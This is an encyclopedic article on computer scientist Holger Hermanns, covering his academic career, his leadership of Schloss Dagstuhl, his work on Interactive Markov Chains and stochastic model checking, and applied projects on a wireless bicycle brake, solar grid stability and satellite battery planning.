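# Holger Hermanns: career and work

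## Training, posts and honours

Holger Hermanns is a German computer scientist who holds the chair of Dependable Systems and Software at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. Since May 2025 he has also been Scientific Director of Schloss Dagstuhl, a meeting and research centre for computer science in northern Saarland. His field is formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually with a computer's help, that a model of a system has a stated property. Much of his work adds time and chance to the model, so that the answer can be a number, such as the probability of a failure within a year, as well as a yes or a no. In the biography in Academia Europaea's *Holger Hermanns*, he counts more than 250 peer-reviewed papers that he has written or co-written, and describes himself as an "outspoken proponent of proactive algorithmic accountability", an interest also reflected in his later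 research on emissions software and human oversight.

### Posts

Hermanns studied computer science in Germany and applied mathematics in France, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Holger Hermanns*. From 1993 to 1998 he was a research associate at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, in its Institut für Mathematische Maschinen und Datenverarbeitung (institute for mathematical machines and data processing). He took his doctorate there in 1998 with a thesis on Interactive Markov Chains, then moved to the University of Twente in the Netherlands as a researcher in the Formal Methods and Tools group. Twente made him an associate professor in 2001. In 2003 he took up the Saarland chair but kept the Dutch post part-time until 2006.

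Most of these dates come from the list of positions in Academia Europaea's *Holger Hermanns*, which Hermanns himself last edited in June 2021, so they are his own account. Schloss Dagstuhl (2025) gave the same years for the doctorate and the Saarland professorship when it announced his appointment, but such press releases are usually based on the appointee's CV.

At Saarland University, Hermanns was dean of studies of the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science from April 2004 to March 2006, while he still had duties at Twente. He was dean of the faculty from April 2010 to March 2012. The exact months come from his own page at Saarland University.

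Between the two terms, from 2007 to 2010, he was a part-time invited professor in Grenoble at INRIA, the French national research institute for computer science. In 2013 he held an Otto Mønsted Guest Professorship at the Technical University of Denmark. Schloss Dagstuhl also lists a visiting professorship in Guangzhou, China, without giving a year. Hubert Garavel, an INRIA researcher from Grenoble, joined Hermanns's chair in Saarbrücken part-time after winning the 2011 Gay-Lussac Humboldt Research Award.

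The European Research Council (ERC) awarded Hermanns an Advanced Grant in 2016, and in 2019 he initiated the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC), which studies software that can explain its behaviour. According to Schloss Dagstuhl, he has helped to raise more than €25 million in research money. This includes applications he led as a member of various consortia, so his own group did not receive the whole sum.

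### Basic concepts

Hermanns's group at Saarland University, the chair of Dependable Systems and Software, calls a system dependable if people can justifiably rely on the service it delivers. A lift that has not failed yet may have kept working by chance, so calling it dependable requires grounds for expecting it to continue working.

Dependability has several attributes. For the lift in a block of flats, reliability is the chance that it runs for a given period without breaking down, and availability is the share of the time in which it works. Safety means that it does not hurt anyone, for instance by moving with its doors open. An engineer can improve one attribute while making another worse. For example, a lift kept permanently locked on the ground floor is quite safe but never available.

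To verify the lift formally, an engineer writes a model of it, a precise description of the states it can be in and the steps that lead from one state to the next. She then states a property, such as "the cabin never moves while the doors are open", and proves that the model has it. Testing tries some runs of the lift, whereas a proof covers every run the model allows. The proof holds only for the model, so if the engineer left out worn door sensors, one can still cause an accident.

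**Model checking** automates the proof. A program starts from the initial state and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. Suppose the building has five floors. The cabin can be at any of 5 floors, its doors can be open or shut, it can be rising, sinking or still, and each of five call buttons can be lit or dark. That makes at most 5 × 2 × 3 × 2⁵ = 960 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. If the program reaches a state in which the cabin moves with open doors, it prints the steps that led there so the engineer can look for the mistake. If it checks every reachable state without finding such a case, the property holds.

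The difficulty is that the number of states multiplies when systems are combined. Two such lifts side by side have 960², or 921,600, combined states, and three have almost 885 million. Researchers call this the state-space explosion, and much of the field's work goes into avoiding it. The method has nevertheless become standard. According to RITAS's *Joseph Sifakis*, the founder of the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2007 for contributions to the method's theory and application.

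**Process algebra** is a formal language for writing such models. An engineer uses it to build a large system from small interacting processes and to compare processes by equations. The door is one process, which opens, shuts and opens again, and the motor is another. They run side by side and share a step called "depart", which neither can take alone. The door process allows "depart" only when the door is shut, so the motor has to wait until then. The equations work much like those for numbers, so the door beside the motor equals the motor beside the door. Two processes count as equal when no process interacting with them could detect a difference. The engineer can therefore replace a complicated door process with a smaller equal one before combining it with the rest, which keeps the number of states down.

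Engineers model how often the lift breaks down with a **Markov chain**, which moves between states at random, where the next move depends only on the present state. In a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC), the delay before each move is exponentially distributed. If λ is the rate of a move, the chance of still waiting after time t is e^(−λt). Such delays are memoryless, so a lift whose times to breakdown are exponentially distributed is as likely to fail tomorrow after a year of running as it is on the day after a repair.

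The lift has two states, working and broken, with breakdown rate λ and repair rate μ. In the long run it works for a share μ/(λ + μ) of the time. If it runs for 99 days on average before it breaks, and a repair takes one day on average, that share is 99%. The chance that a working lift gets through the next 30 days without a breakdown is e^(−30/99), or about 74%. Its availability is therefore excellent but its reliability is rather poor, and a tenant may care about either. The model assumes that the chance of a breakdown doesn't depend on how long the lift has been running, which is crude for cables that wear out. Modellers accept this assumption because it keeps the equations solvable, and they can approximate other delays by combining several exponential ones in sequence.

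Process algebra describes which steps a system can take together with its partners, and a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) describes how long it waits between steps. Hermanns's doctoral research was about combining the two in one model.

### Service to the field

Schloss Dagstuhl's *Jahresbericht Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes conference papers as the most important part of the computer science literature. The programme committees that select these papers therefore have a good deal of influence over what computer scientists read, and their chairs lead the selection.

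Hermanns co-chaired the committees of three leading conferences in his area in 2006 and 2007. The 2006 conferences were TACAS, on tools and algorithms for building and analysing systems, and CONCUR, on the theory of concurrent systems, whose parts run at the same time. The 2007 conference was CAV, on computer-aided verification. His own page at Saarland University lists these posts, and VIAF's *Hermanns, Holger*, an international library record, independently supports the CAV post by listing the proceedings of CAV 2007 in Berlin among his works. In 2012 he co-chaired the committee of QEST, a conference on the quantitative evaluation of systems.

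Hermanns was vice president of ETAPS, the association behind a yearly group of European software conferences, from 2011 to 2023, and chaired the organising committee of its 2011 meeting. He has sat on the steering committee of TACAS, one of those conferences, since 2015. In 2020 he was conference chair of both LICS, on logic in computer science, and ICALP, a broad conference on theoretical computer science.

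### Schloss Dagstuhl

In the late 1980s the German Informatics Society noticed that many computer scientists were travelling to Oberwolfach, the mathematicians' retreat in the Black Forest, and decided that computer science needed its own retreat. Schloss Dagstuhl opened in 1990 in a manor house built in 1760 near Wadern. Dagstuhl is now jointly funded by the federal and state governments and belongs to the Leibniz Association, a group of 96 German research institutes, libraries and museums.

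The centre's main activity is the Dagstuhl Seminar. Up to four established researchers propose a topic and a guest list. If the centre accepts, about 30 or 45 people, all personally invited, spend up to a week there discussing unfinished work. The staff mix up the seating at meals to break up cliques. The German science news service idw reported that one seminar dealt with the conditions for effective human supervision of AI systems.

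The centre also runs dblp, an open database of computer science publications with more than 8.2 million entries. Its open-access publishing house has a main series, LIPIcs, which published 1,697 conference papers in 2025.

Two managing directors represent the centre together. Heike Meißner has handled the technical and administrative side since 2014. The Scientific Director sets the scientific goals, plans the programme and chairs the Scientific Directorate, the panel of researchers that reviews seminar proposals. In 2025, the centre approved 83 of 159 proposals. The supervisory board appoints the Scientific Director for five years on the advice of a selection committee, and Hermanns's present term runs until the spring of 2030.

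Hermanns took over as head of Schloss Dagstuhl on 1 May 2025 from Raimund Seidel, who was moving to a new post as a vice president of Saarland University. Seidel had led the centre for 11 years, through the pandemic and two successful evaluations. The Turing Award winner Robert Tarjan gave a lecture at his farewell on 16 May. Saarland's economics minister, Jürgen Barke, welcomed the continuity, and Hermanns did have long ties to the centre. Schloss Dagstuhl described him as a regular seminar guest for decades. He had been president of the Friends of Dagstuhl, the centre's support association, from 2013 to 2023, and had chaired the board of trustees of its foundation. He spoke about the new job on the regional radio station SR kultur on 10 May, in a programme announced in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Interview der Woche mit Prof. Holger Hermanns* (2025).

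A year into the post, in the spring of 2026, Hermanns signed the foreword to the centre's annual report. He reported a record 80 seminars and workshops in 2025 and called these meetings the heart of the institution. But he also wrote that automated traffic to dblp had risen massively, and that keeping such a service stable takes constant adaptation and forward-looking investment. According to the Schloss Dagstuhl report, AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, had increased the number of internet addresses accessing dblp more than thirtyfold, and the database had suffered some prolonged outages. Staff and energy costs have also risen much faster than public funding, and from 2026 seminar guests pay €10 more per day.

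### Honours

Hermanns received his first personal honour in 2001, while at Twente. It was the Vernieuwingsimpuls (roughly, "innovation impulse"), a Dutch award meant to give talented researchers room for their own work. According to the list he edited for Academia Europaea, the award came jointly from the Dutch education minister, the national research council NWO and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. Twente promoted him the same year.

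In 2013, Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, elected Hermanns to its informatics section. The same year, the Fakultätentag Informatik, the assembly of Germany's computer science faculties, gave its annual prize to Hermanns and his colleague Christian Eisentraut for a course on concurrent programming. Saarland University lists the course as a mandatory part of the bachelor's curriculum in Saarbrücken.

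Concurrent programming means writing programs in which several activities run at once and share data. Beginners find it hard because some errors appear only with particular timing. Suppose two activities each add one to a shared counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both write 6, and one addition is lost. On most runs, one activity finishes before the other reads the counter, which then correctly reaches 7, so a student can test the program many times without seeing the error.

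## Interactive Markov Chains and model checking at Erlangen and Twente

### Performance models in the early 1990s

When Hermanns came to Erlangen in 1993, Ulrich Herzog's group there was looking for ways to predict how fast and reliably a computer system would run before anyone built it. Engineers usually designed a whole system and tested its functions before they considered its performance. If it was too slow, they had to redesign hardware and software at considerable cost. They could have used Markov chains to find such problems earlier, but a chain for a telephone network can have millions of states, far too many to write by hand. In *Process algebra for performance evaluation* (2002), Hermanns, Herzog and Katoen called the discipline "an art mastered by a small group of specialists".

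Herzog wanted to build the chains from small parts, as process algebra already did for models without time. In the early 1990s he proposed a forerunner of the language TIPP ("timed processes and performance evaluation"). Jane Hillston independently developed a similar language, PEPA, in Edinburgh, and Marco Bernardo and Roberto Gorrieri followed with EMPA. In all three, a typical step is a pair (a, λ), meaning that action a happens after an exponentially distributed delay with rate λ. The engineer describes the parts, and a program generates the Markov chain.

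Pairing each action with a rate causes problems when two parts share an action. Suppose a lift can depart only when its motor and door are both ready. The motor has a rate of 2 per minute, so it needs 30 seconds on average, and the door has a rate of 3 per minute, so it needs 20. *Process Algebra and Markov Chains* (2001), by Brinksma and Hermanns, compares how the languages time the shared departure. TIPP multiplies the rates to get 6 per minute, so the lift would depart after 10 seconds on average, which is less than either part needs alone. PEPA takes the smaller rate, which gives 30 seconds. EMPA lets only one partner set the rate and treats the others as passive, so it cannot directly describe this lift.

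A real lift waits for whichever part is slower each time, which takes 38 seconds on average. No single rate can describe that wait, because the longer of two exponential delays is not exponentially distributed.

### Two kinds of step

Hermanns's solution, in the thesis he completed in spring 1998, was to stop tying actions to rates. An Interactive Markov Chain (IMC) has two separate prefixes:

- a.E is a process that can take action a, together with any partners that share it, and then behaves as E.
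- (λ).E is a process that waits and then behaves as E. The wait is over by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt).

The motor becomes (2).depart.M and the door becomes (3).depart.D, where M and D stand for what each does next. The two delays run independently, and the shared action happens once both are over. The language therefore needs no rule for combining rates.

The chance that both delays are still running after t minutes is e^(−2t) × e^(−3t) = e^(−5t), so the first one ends after 1/5 of a minute, or 12 seconds, on average. The motor finishes first with probability 2/5 and the door with probability 3/5. Because the delays are memoryless, the door takes another 20 seconds on average if the motor finishes first, and the motor takes another 30 if the door does. The average total is 12 + 2/5 × 20 + 3/5 × 30 = 38 seconds.

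Brinksma and Hermanns set out the algebra as a short list of equations, in which "+" stands for a choice. If two racing delays lead to the same process, one faster delay can replace them:

(λ).E + (μ).E = (λ+μ).E

Actions follow a different rule, a.E + a.E = a.E, since offering the same action twice adds nothing.

Another equation concerns internal actions, written τ, which no other process can influence:

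(λ).E + τ.F = τ.F

This is the principle of **maximal progress**. Nothing can hold up an internal action, and the probability that a delay ends immediately is 1 − e^0 = 0, so the internal action always comes first. The equation fails for a visible action, because the partner may not be ready. For example, depart.P + (λ).Q can describe a lift that waits for permission to depart and gives up if permission takes too long. Once the model is complete, the engineer hides its actions, making them internal. The equation then removes every delay that competes with one of them.

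Two delays in sequence, however, cannot be merged into one. Two delays in a row, each with rate 2 per hour, together last an hour on average, as does a single delay with rate 1 per hour. But the single delay ends within the first six minutes with probability 9.5%, and the sequence with probability only 1.8%, because both of its delays have to be short. Any single rate would distort the timing, so the algebra keeps every delay in a sequence. This requires more states, but sequences can also approximate other waits. For example, thirty delays in a row, each with rate 10, come close to a fixed wait of 3 time units.

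Hermanns revised the thesis at Twente, and Springer published it in 2002 as *Interactive Markov chains. And the quest for quantified quality*. In the preface, Hermanns (2002) thanked Herzog and Ed Brinksma, a computer scientist at Twente, for their support with both the thesis and the book.

### Merging equivalent states

Even a model built from small parts can grow too large to analyse. Hermanns reduced such models by merging equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if they can take the same actions into equivalent states and if they move into each group of equivalent states at the same total rate. Suppose a plant has two identical pumps, each with failure rate 0.1. It makes no difference which pump fails first, so a single state, "one pump broken", can replace the separate states for each pump's failure, and the plant enters it at rate 0.2.

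For ordinary Markov chains, this equivalence is the same as lumpability, a condition that performance analysts already used to shrink chains. According to Hermanns and colleagues, process algebra provided the first efficient way to compute it. Process algebra also let engineers shrink a model piece by piece, so they might never have to build the full model.

The Erlangen group automated this in the TIPPtool, a program it had started in 1992 to show that its ideas were feasible. In *Compositional performance modelling with the TIPPtool*, Hermanns, Herzog and colleagues (2000) gave a small example in which customers join one of two queues, each with room for three customers and its own server. The full model has 128 states, and merging reduces it to 22. Working piece by piece, the user starts with one queue and its server, which have 8 states and shrink to 5. Combining two of these reduced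 models gives 25 states, which shrink to 15, mainly because the queues are interchangeable. Adding the arrivals gives 30 states, the most at any step, which shrink to the same 22.

Hermanns and Joost-Pieter Katoen tried the approach on a much larger model, of an ordinary telephone system. They started from an untimed description of what the system does and added each delay as a separate process running beside it, so they didn't have to rewrite the description. Each delay process shares two actions with the telephone system, one that starts the delay and one that can't occur until the delay is over. In his preface, Hermanns gave the model's size as several million states, while Brinksma and Hermanns put it at more than ten million. Merging states part by part reduced the model to a Markov chain of 720 states.

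Other models shrink far less. In *The How and Why of Interactive Markov Chains* (2010), Hermanns and Katoen reproduced figures for a train-control model whose largest version had 1.35 million states. Building it took almost three days, and 416,274 states remained at the end.

### Open choices and stopped time

In the queueing example, a customer may arrive when both queues have room. The model does not specify which queue the customer joins, so there is no single probability that the customer will be served within, say, five minutes. Hermanns and colleagues resolved this by adding a rule for choosing a queue. For years, analysts could calculate results only for IMCs in which no such choice remained after the merging, because only those became ordinary Markov chains.

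Zhang and Neuhäußer removed this restriction in *Model Checking Interactive Markov Chains* (2010). They used schedulers, which are rules for making the choices that the model leaves open. A scheduler may take into account the time and everything that has happened so far. Each scheduler yields a probability, and the analyst calculates the highest and lowest that any scheduler can achieve. For this calculation, they cut time into short steps and proved a limit on the resulting error, so the user can fix the accuracy in advance. Long deadlines require much more computation, since the bound on the main part of the work grows with the square of the deadline.

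Hermanns and Katoen gave an example in which the best choice depends on the deadline. The first option has a 50% chance of leading to the goal, after an average delay of one time unit. The second leads there almost surely but takes about three units. With a deadline of 2 units, the first option succeeds with probability 43% and the second with only about 2%. With a deadline of 5 units, the first still succeeds less than half the time, while the second almost never fails. *Quantitative timed analysis of interactive Markov chains* later extended this kind of analysis with algorithms for the longest and shortest expected times and for long-run averages.

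Open choices can also be a reason to use IMCs. Engineers draw fault trees to show which combinations of broken parts bring down a plant, and dynamic fault trees add spare parts and the order of failures. An early attempt to translate dynamic fault trees into ordinary Markov chains exposed ambiguities, because some trees leave a choice open. Hermanns and Katoen described a later translation that turns each element of the tree into a small IMC and runs these in parallel. Arnold, Gebler and colleagues list several other engineering notations that researchers have given a precise meaning in this way in *A Tutorial on Interactive Markov Chains*.

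Another limit comes from maximal progress. In the version of the semantics that Brinksma and Hermanns presented, a process may let time pass only if it has no internal step to take. A process in a loop of internal steps always has one, so time stops, even if the engineer wrote a delay that leads out of the loop. Brinksma and Hermanns called this "awkward" and pointed to an alternative that leaves the delays in the model and builds maximal progress into the definition of equivalence. That definition is more complicated, but Hermanns and Katoen adopted the approach in 2010.

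Before calculating probabilities, Zhang and Neuhäußer delete every delay that competes with an internal step, so a process can still take internal steps for ever without time passing. They also let time stop in a state with no outgoing transitions, but note that a modeller can keep the clock running by adding a delay that leads back to the same state.

### Model checking with a clock

By the late 1990s, engineers could use process algebra to build large Markov chains, but they still had few automatic ways to check them. Siegle (2002) recalled in *Behaviour analysis of communication systems* that Katoen lectured on model checking at Erlangen in the winter of 1997–98. Siegle was a colleague of Hermanns in Herzog's group, which began a joint project with the University of Birmingham in October 1998.

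Katoen and Christel Baier had their first ideas for checking continuous-time Markov chains while in Birmingham for a meeting of German and British research groups. They and Hermanns told the story in Process Algebra Diary's *Orna Kupferman's Interview with Christel Baier, Holger Hermanns and Joost-Pieter Katoen* (2022). Baier and Katoen were thinking mainly about deadlines. Back in Germany, Hermanns suggested adding questions about the long run, such as what share of the time a system works.

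The three wrote such questions in CSL, or continuous stochastic logic. In a simplified notation, the formula

P≤0.4 [ broken within 5 hours ]

is true of a state if the chance of a breakdown within the next 5 hours is at most 0.4. With Hermanns's operator, S≥0.99 [ working ] means that the system works at least 99% of the time in the long run. An engineer can also put one formula inside another, for instance to require that in the long run the system spends 99% of its time in states from which a breakdown within 5 hours is unlikely. Before this work, Hermanns said in Saarland Informatics Campus' *Passed the test of time*, performance evaluation had a rather limited "catalogue of questions".

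The hard part was the deadline. For the chance of reaching a target state eventually, with no time limit, researchers already knew how to set up and solve a system of linear equations. For a deadline d, Baier, Katoen and Hermanns split the time in two. The system spends some time x in its present state s, then moves to a next state s′ and has d − x left to reach the target from there. If p(s, d) is the probability of reaching the target from s in time, then for every state that is not a target

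p(s, d) = ∫₀ᵈ E(s) · e^(−E(s)x) · Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′, d − x) dx.

Here E(s) is the total rate of leaving s, P(s, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all next states. For a target state, p is 1. The unknown p appears on both sides of the equation, so the solution is a fixed point, a function that the right-hand side maps to itself.

In their 1999 paper, *Approximate symbolic model checking of continuous-time Markov chains*, they proposed computing the integrals with decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a graph that stores a large table compactly by keeping only one copy of repeated parts, and theirs could hold real numbers as well as true and false. The equation outlasted this method of solving it. They said in the interview that they later found much more efficient techniques, and Zhang and Neuhäußer note that repeated integration is numerically unstable.

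The three worked out a more efficient method with Boudewijn Haverkort. They first presented it at the CAV conference in 2000, and the journal version, *Model-checking algorithms for continuous-time Markov chains*, followed in 2003. The method relies on transient analysis, a standard calculation of the probability that a chain is in a given state at a given moment. This calculation alone does not give the probability that the chain enters that state at any time up to that moment. Suppose a machine fails at a rate of 0.1 per hour and mechanics repair it at a rate of 1 per hour. The chance that it is broken after exactly 5 hours is only about 9%, because the mechanics have repaired most earlier failures by then. An engineer who wants to know the chance that the machine fails at any time within 5 hours must count those repaired failures too.

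The solution is to make the target states **absorbing** by deleting every step that leads out of them. If nobody repairs the machine, it is broken at hour 5 if and only if it has failed by then. The standard calculation now gives 1 − e^(−0.1 × 5) = 0.393, so the bound of 0.4 holds. For 6 hours the probability is 0.451 and the bound fails. If the system must reach its target without first entering a forbidden state, the engineer makes the forbidden states absorbing as well, so that a run that enters one can never reach the target. Hermanns and Katoen later extended this reduction to IMCs.

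Joachim Meyer-Kayser, a member of the research group that Siegle led at Erlangen, wrote ETMCC, a program for model checking stochastic systems.

### Awards and industrial use

In 2022, the 1999 paper received a Test-of-Time Award from CONCUR, the conference where it first appeared. In its citation, CONCUR (2022) credited Baier, Katoen and Hermanns with the first symbolic model-checking algorithm for systems that combine chance with real time. "Symbolic" means the algorithm works on compact diagrams instead of listing states one by one. The three said more cautiously in an interview that theirs was one of the first papers, "perhaps even the first", to use such diagrams for real-time stochastic processes.

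The 2003 paper won the 2023 Jean-Claude Laprie Award, which recognises papers that have shaped research or practice in dependable computing. IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international body of dependability researchers, gave the jury's reasons in *Baier, Haverkort, Hermanns, and Katoen Win the 2023 Jean-Claude Laprie Award* (28 April 2023). It described the paper as a theoretical foundation for the model-checking tools GreatSPN, PRISM, STORM and COMPASS. For GreatSPN, this can apply only to later additions, since a version of the program already existed in 1995.

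IFIP Working Group 10.4 also said that the European Space Agency used the approach to evaluate the dependability of space systems and that BMW used it to evaluate designs for autonomous driving. Hermanns and Katoen had described COMPASS in 2010 as an agency project that used IMCs to model faults and recovery, which is consistent with the first claim. Saarland Informatics Campus repeated both claims and added that nuclear power plants use systems based on the approach, but it named no plant, and the working group did not mention any.

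## Brakes, power grids and satellites: applied work at Saarland

The chair of Dependable Systems and Software develops methods for predicting a system's dependability while engineers are still designing it. Saarland University names cars, aircraft and energy production as typical fields of use. The chair's main software is the Modest Toolset, which Arnd Hartmanns began in 2008 as a student at Saarland. An engineer models a system in the Modest language, which can express deadlines, random delays and open choices. The tools then either check all the model's behaviour or estimate probabilities from many random simulation runs, as Hartmanns explained in *On the Analysis of Stochastic Timed Systems* (2015).

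### A bicycle brake without a cable

By 2011 Hermanns and his group had built a cruiser bicycle with a front brake that works by radio. The rider squeezes a rubber grip on the right handlebar, and a pressure sensor inside it activates a transmitter in a box the size of a cigarette packet. A receiver on the fork passes the signal to an actuator, which works the disc brake. The tighter the rider squeezes, the harder the bicycle brakes. Other transmitters on the frame repeat the signal.

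A radio brake is a demanding test because the signal has to arrive in time. Hermanns said in a university press release (Mohr, 2012, *Cebit 2012*) that wireless networks are never fail-safe, but that there were already concrete plans to use them in European trains. Experiments with trains or aircraft would be complicated and could endanger lives, so the group tested its methods on a bicycle. Mohr gave the brake's response time as 250 milliseconds, during which a cyclist riding at 30 km/h covers about two metres.

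Graf, Hermanns and colleagues modelled the brake and examined its design by verification and simulation in *A verified wireless safety critical hard real-time design* (2011). According to Mohr, the group used algorithms that engineers normally apply to control systems for aircraft and chemical factories. Hermanns put the failure rate at three in a trillion braking attempts, which he called "not perfect, but acceptable". CORDIS, the EU's research information service, gave the reliability as 99.999999999997% in *Scientists develop wireless bicycle brake*. That figure has two nines too many, as Hermanns's failure rate corresponds to 99.9999999997%.

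This rate was calculated. It could not have been measured on the bicycle, because a trillion braking attempts at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. Such calculations depend heavily on how the model treats lost messages. If the senders transmit four copies of a message, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of getting lost, all four will be lost once in a trillion attempts. But if a single source of interference blocks all four once in a million attempts, the brake fails at least a million times as often.

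Mohr's release does not give the loss rates behind the figure or specify whether it covers faults such as a flat battery or a jammed actuator, so it is unclear whether three in a trillion is the chance that the whole brake fails.

### Solar panels that switch off together

The alternating current in the European grid has a target frequency of 50 Hz. When generators feed in more power than consumers use, the frequency rises. A 2007 regulation therefore required small solar generators in Germany to shut off as soon as they measured more than 50.2 Hz.

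This was reasonable while there were few of them. But owners installed 7.5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2011, although the government's target, announced in 2009, was 1.5 gigawatts per year. About three quarters of the small generators had no remote control. Hartmanns, Hermanns and Berrang explained in *A Comparative Analysis of Decentralized Power Grid Stabilization Strategies* (2012) that the generators would all detect the high frequency at almost the same time and shut off together. The sudden loss of power would make the frequency drop, so they would all switch on again and push it back up. The resulting oscillation could affect all of Europe.

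Hartmanns and colleagues reproduced the effect in Modest with a model of 32 rooftop generators, which together could raise the frequency by 0.3 Hz. Each generator measures the frequency at regular intervals and then decides whether to run. When decisions took effect immediately, the rule worked tolerably well, because one generator would switch on, push the frequency over the limit and cause the next one to switch off. When decisions took effect only after nine tenths of the interval, most generators decided before the others' decisions had changed the frequency, which then swung wildly.

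Computer networks have a similar problem. If two devices on an old-style Ethernet cable send at the same moment, their messages collide, and if both wait equally long before trying again, they collide again. Each device therefore waits a random time, drawn from a longer range after every failed attempt, a method called **exponential backoff**. In *An Internet Inspired Approach to Power Grid Stability*, Hermanns and Hartmanns drew strong analogies between running the internet and running a future power grid.

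But randomness alone did not stabilise the simulated grid. Exponential backoff barely reduced the swings, because the generators still made most of their decisions at the same time. They switched on and reset their waiting times as soon as the frequency became safe, so the waits never grew long enough to spread out their decisions. Having each generator switch off at random 5% of the time did not help either.

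Making each generator's chance of running depend on the frequency did help. A generator is certain to switch on at 50.0 Hz and certain to stay off at 50.4 Hz. Between these frequencies the probability falls in a straight line, reaching one half at the 50.2 Hz limit. At 50.1 Hz, each of the 32 generators runs with probability 0.75, so about 24 of them run, and at 50.3 Hz about 8 do. Each generator is still either fully on or off, but their total output now changes gradually with the frequency, and they don't have to communicate.

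Adding exponential backoff to this rule kept the frequency below 50.2 Hz for more of the time. It also made the rule more robust. With 64 generators of the same size, the frequency was more likely to pass 50.4 Hz, where every generator switches off. Severe oscillations returned without backoff but shrank over time with it. Even with backoff, the grid was less stable than with 32 generators.

Another rule borrowed from the internet did about as well. Under TCP, the protocol that shares out bandwidth, a sender raises its speed in small steps and cuts it by a fixed factor when the network is congested. Solar generators that adjusted their output this way delivered slightly more useful power than the randomised ones but spent less time in the safe range. They also shared production less fairly, since a generator that started with a high output tended to keep it.

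The German electrical engineering association VDE had meanwhile introduced a smoother rule, under which a generator reduces its output by 40% per hertz above 50.2 Hz, so at 50.7 Hz it still delivers 80%. In the simulation this rule caused no oscillations, but it did not bring the frequency back below 50.2 Hz. Hartmanns and colleagues thought its designers probably had not intended it to, and that conventional power stations could lower the frequency instead.

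The group tested the rules only in simulation, not on real solar panels. The model also exaggerates each generator's influence, because a single neighbourhood has almost no effect on a frequency that all of Europe shares. The simulations are better evidence of how the rules compare with each other than of how the European grid would behave.

### POWVER and the kinetic battery model

The European Research Council awarded Hermanns an Advanced Grant in 2016 for a project named POWVER. The grant was €2,425,000 and ran from 1 September 2016 to 31 August 2021, according to *Power to the People. Verified*, a copy of the EU's project data published by "Opendata, web and dolomites".

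The project started from a complaint about software that locks people out of products they own. Its official description on CORDIS includes the line "Soon you will no longer be able to repair your bike." Hermanns wanted owners to be able to change the software in their devices. But a small change to a charging program might wear out the battery or make charging unsafe, so the project aimed to develop ways to calculate such effects in advance. It focused on software that manages electric power.

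The final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, lists work on charging standards for light electric vehicles and on car emissions. The group also built an electrically assisted dandy horse, an early bicycle without pedals, to try out its verification methods. The report's first item is a method for planning the work of small satellites, which Hermanns and his partners began developing in an earlier EU project, SENSATION.

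To plan a satellite's work, an operator has to know how much power its battery can still deliver. The obvious method is to count energy in and energy out, as if the battery were a tank. Real batteries deliver less in total when they discharge quickly, and they recover somewhat when they rest. The **kinetic battery model** captures both effects by dividing the charge between two tanks with a narrow pipe between them. The available charge a can power a device immediately. The bound charge b has to flow through the pipe first:

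da/dt = −I + p · ( b/(1−c) − a/c )

db/dt = p · ( a/c − b/(1−c) )

Here I is the load, which is negative while the battery charges. The number c, between 0 and 1, is the width of the available tank, and 1 − c is the width of the bound one, so a/c and b/(1−c) are the levels of liquid in the two tanks. Charge flows from the higher level to the lower at a speed set by p. Adding the equations cancels the flow through the pipe, so the total charge falls at rate I, as in the plain count. But the battery now stops working when a reaches zero, even if b does not.

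For example, a full battery might hold 100 units of charge, half in each tank (c = 0.5), with p = 0.25 per hour. At a load of 10 units per hour, the plain count predicts 10 hours of power and the kinetic model predicts 9. At 100 units per hour, the plain count predicts one hour, but the kinetic model predicts only 34 minutes. At that point 43 units remain, all of them bound, and after an hour's rest about 14 of them are available again. A plain energy count is therefore most misleading when a satellite runs several power-hungry instruments at once.

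### Planning for GomX-3

The Danish company GomSpace built and operated GomX-3, a 3 kg satellite about the size of a shoebox, for the European Space Agency. The satellite left the International Space Station on 5 October 2015. It tracked aircraft, monitored the radio beams of Inmarsat communications satellites, and tested a fast X-band transmitter that had never flown in space. The transmitter drew about 9 watts, 33 times as much as the onboard computer. Each orbit took the satellite through the Earth's shadow, where it depended on its battery. If the charge fell below 40%, the satellite went into Safe Mode and switched off everything inessential, including its experiments.

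*Mastering operational limitations of LEO satellites* (Nies, Stenger and colleagues, 2018) describes how the group planned the satellite's work in low Earth orbit (LEO) one to three days ahead. They modelled its jobs, position, sunlight and battery as **priced timed automata**, which are state machines that have clocks and keep a running total, here of penalties. Each job has a time window, for example while a ground station is in view, and a plan incurs a penalty for every unit of time it leaves a window unused. The program Uppaal Cora then searches for the plan with the lowest total penalty.

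The engineers wanted two X-band transmissions for each Inmarsat observation, enough to send the data to Earth. The group set the penalties to produce this ratio. Each minute of missed observation carried a penalty of twice the average length of a transmission window, and each minute of missed transmission carried a penalty of the average length of an observation window. Missing an average observation therefore incurred the same penalty as missing two average transmissions.

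Even one day had too many possible plans for a simple search, so Nies and colleagues added shortcuts, including a limit on how fast the battery could discharge. In their example, the program examined about 172,000 states with all the shortcuts and 6 million when only the discharge limit was removed. The limit also ruled out many plans that looked good but would have strained the real battery.

Uppaal Cora cannot handle the kinetic equations, so it used a simple energy count. The group therefore tested each finished plan on a kinetic model that started with a probability distribution around the estimated charge and added random noise to the load of every job. They calculated how the distribution changed from job to job and added up the probability that the charge had fallen dangerously low. They did this without random trials and rounded the results so as not to understate the risk. If the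 risk was too high, they discarded the plan and had the program generate another. When no plans with equally low penalties remained, they raised the minimum charge slightly and searched again.

Nies and colleagues reported three flights:

| Start | Length | Lowest charge in the plan | Calculated risk of Safe Mode | Times in Safe Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2015 | 24 hours | 40.3% | about 19.3% | 2 |
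| 14 February 2016 | 36 hours | 69.0% | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0 |
| 20 March 2016 | 60 hours | 55.9% | below 1% | 0 |

The November plan scheduled as many Inmarsat observations as possible. By a simple calculation, the battery charge would have stayed just above the 40% limit, but under the kinetic model the chance of it falling below was nearly one in five. The satellite briefly entered Safe Mode twice. For the later flights, the engineers raised the planning limit to 55%, which left a margin.

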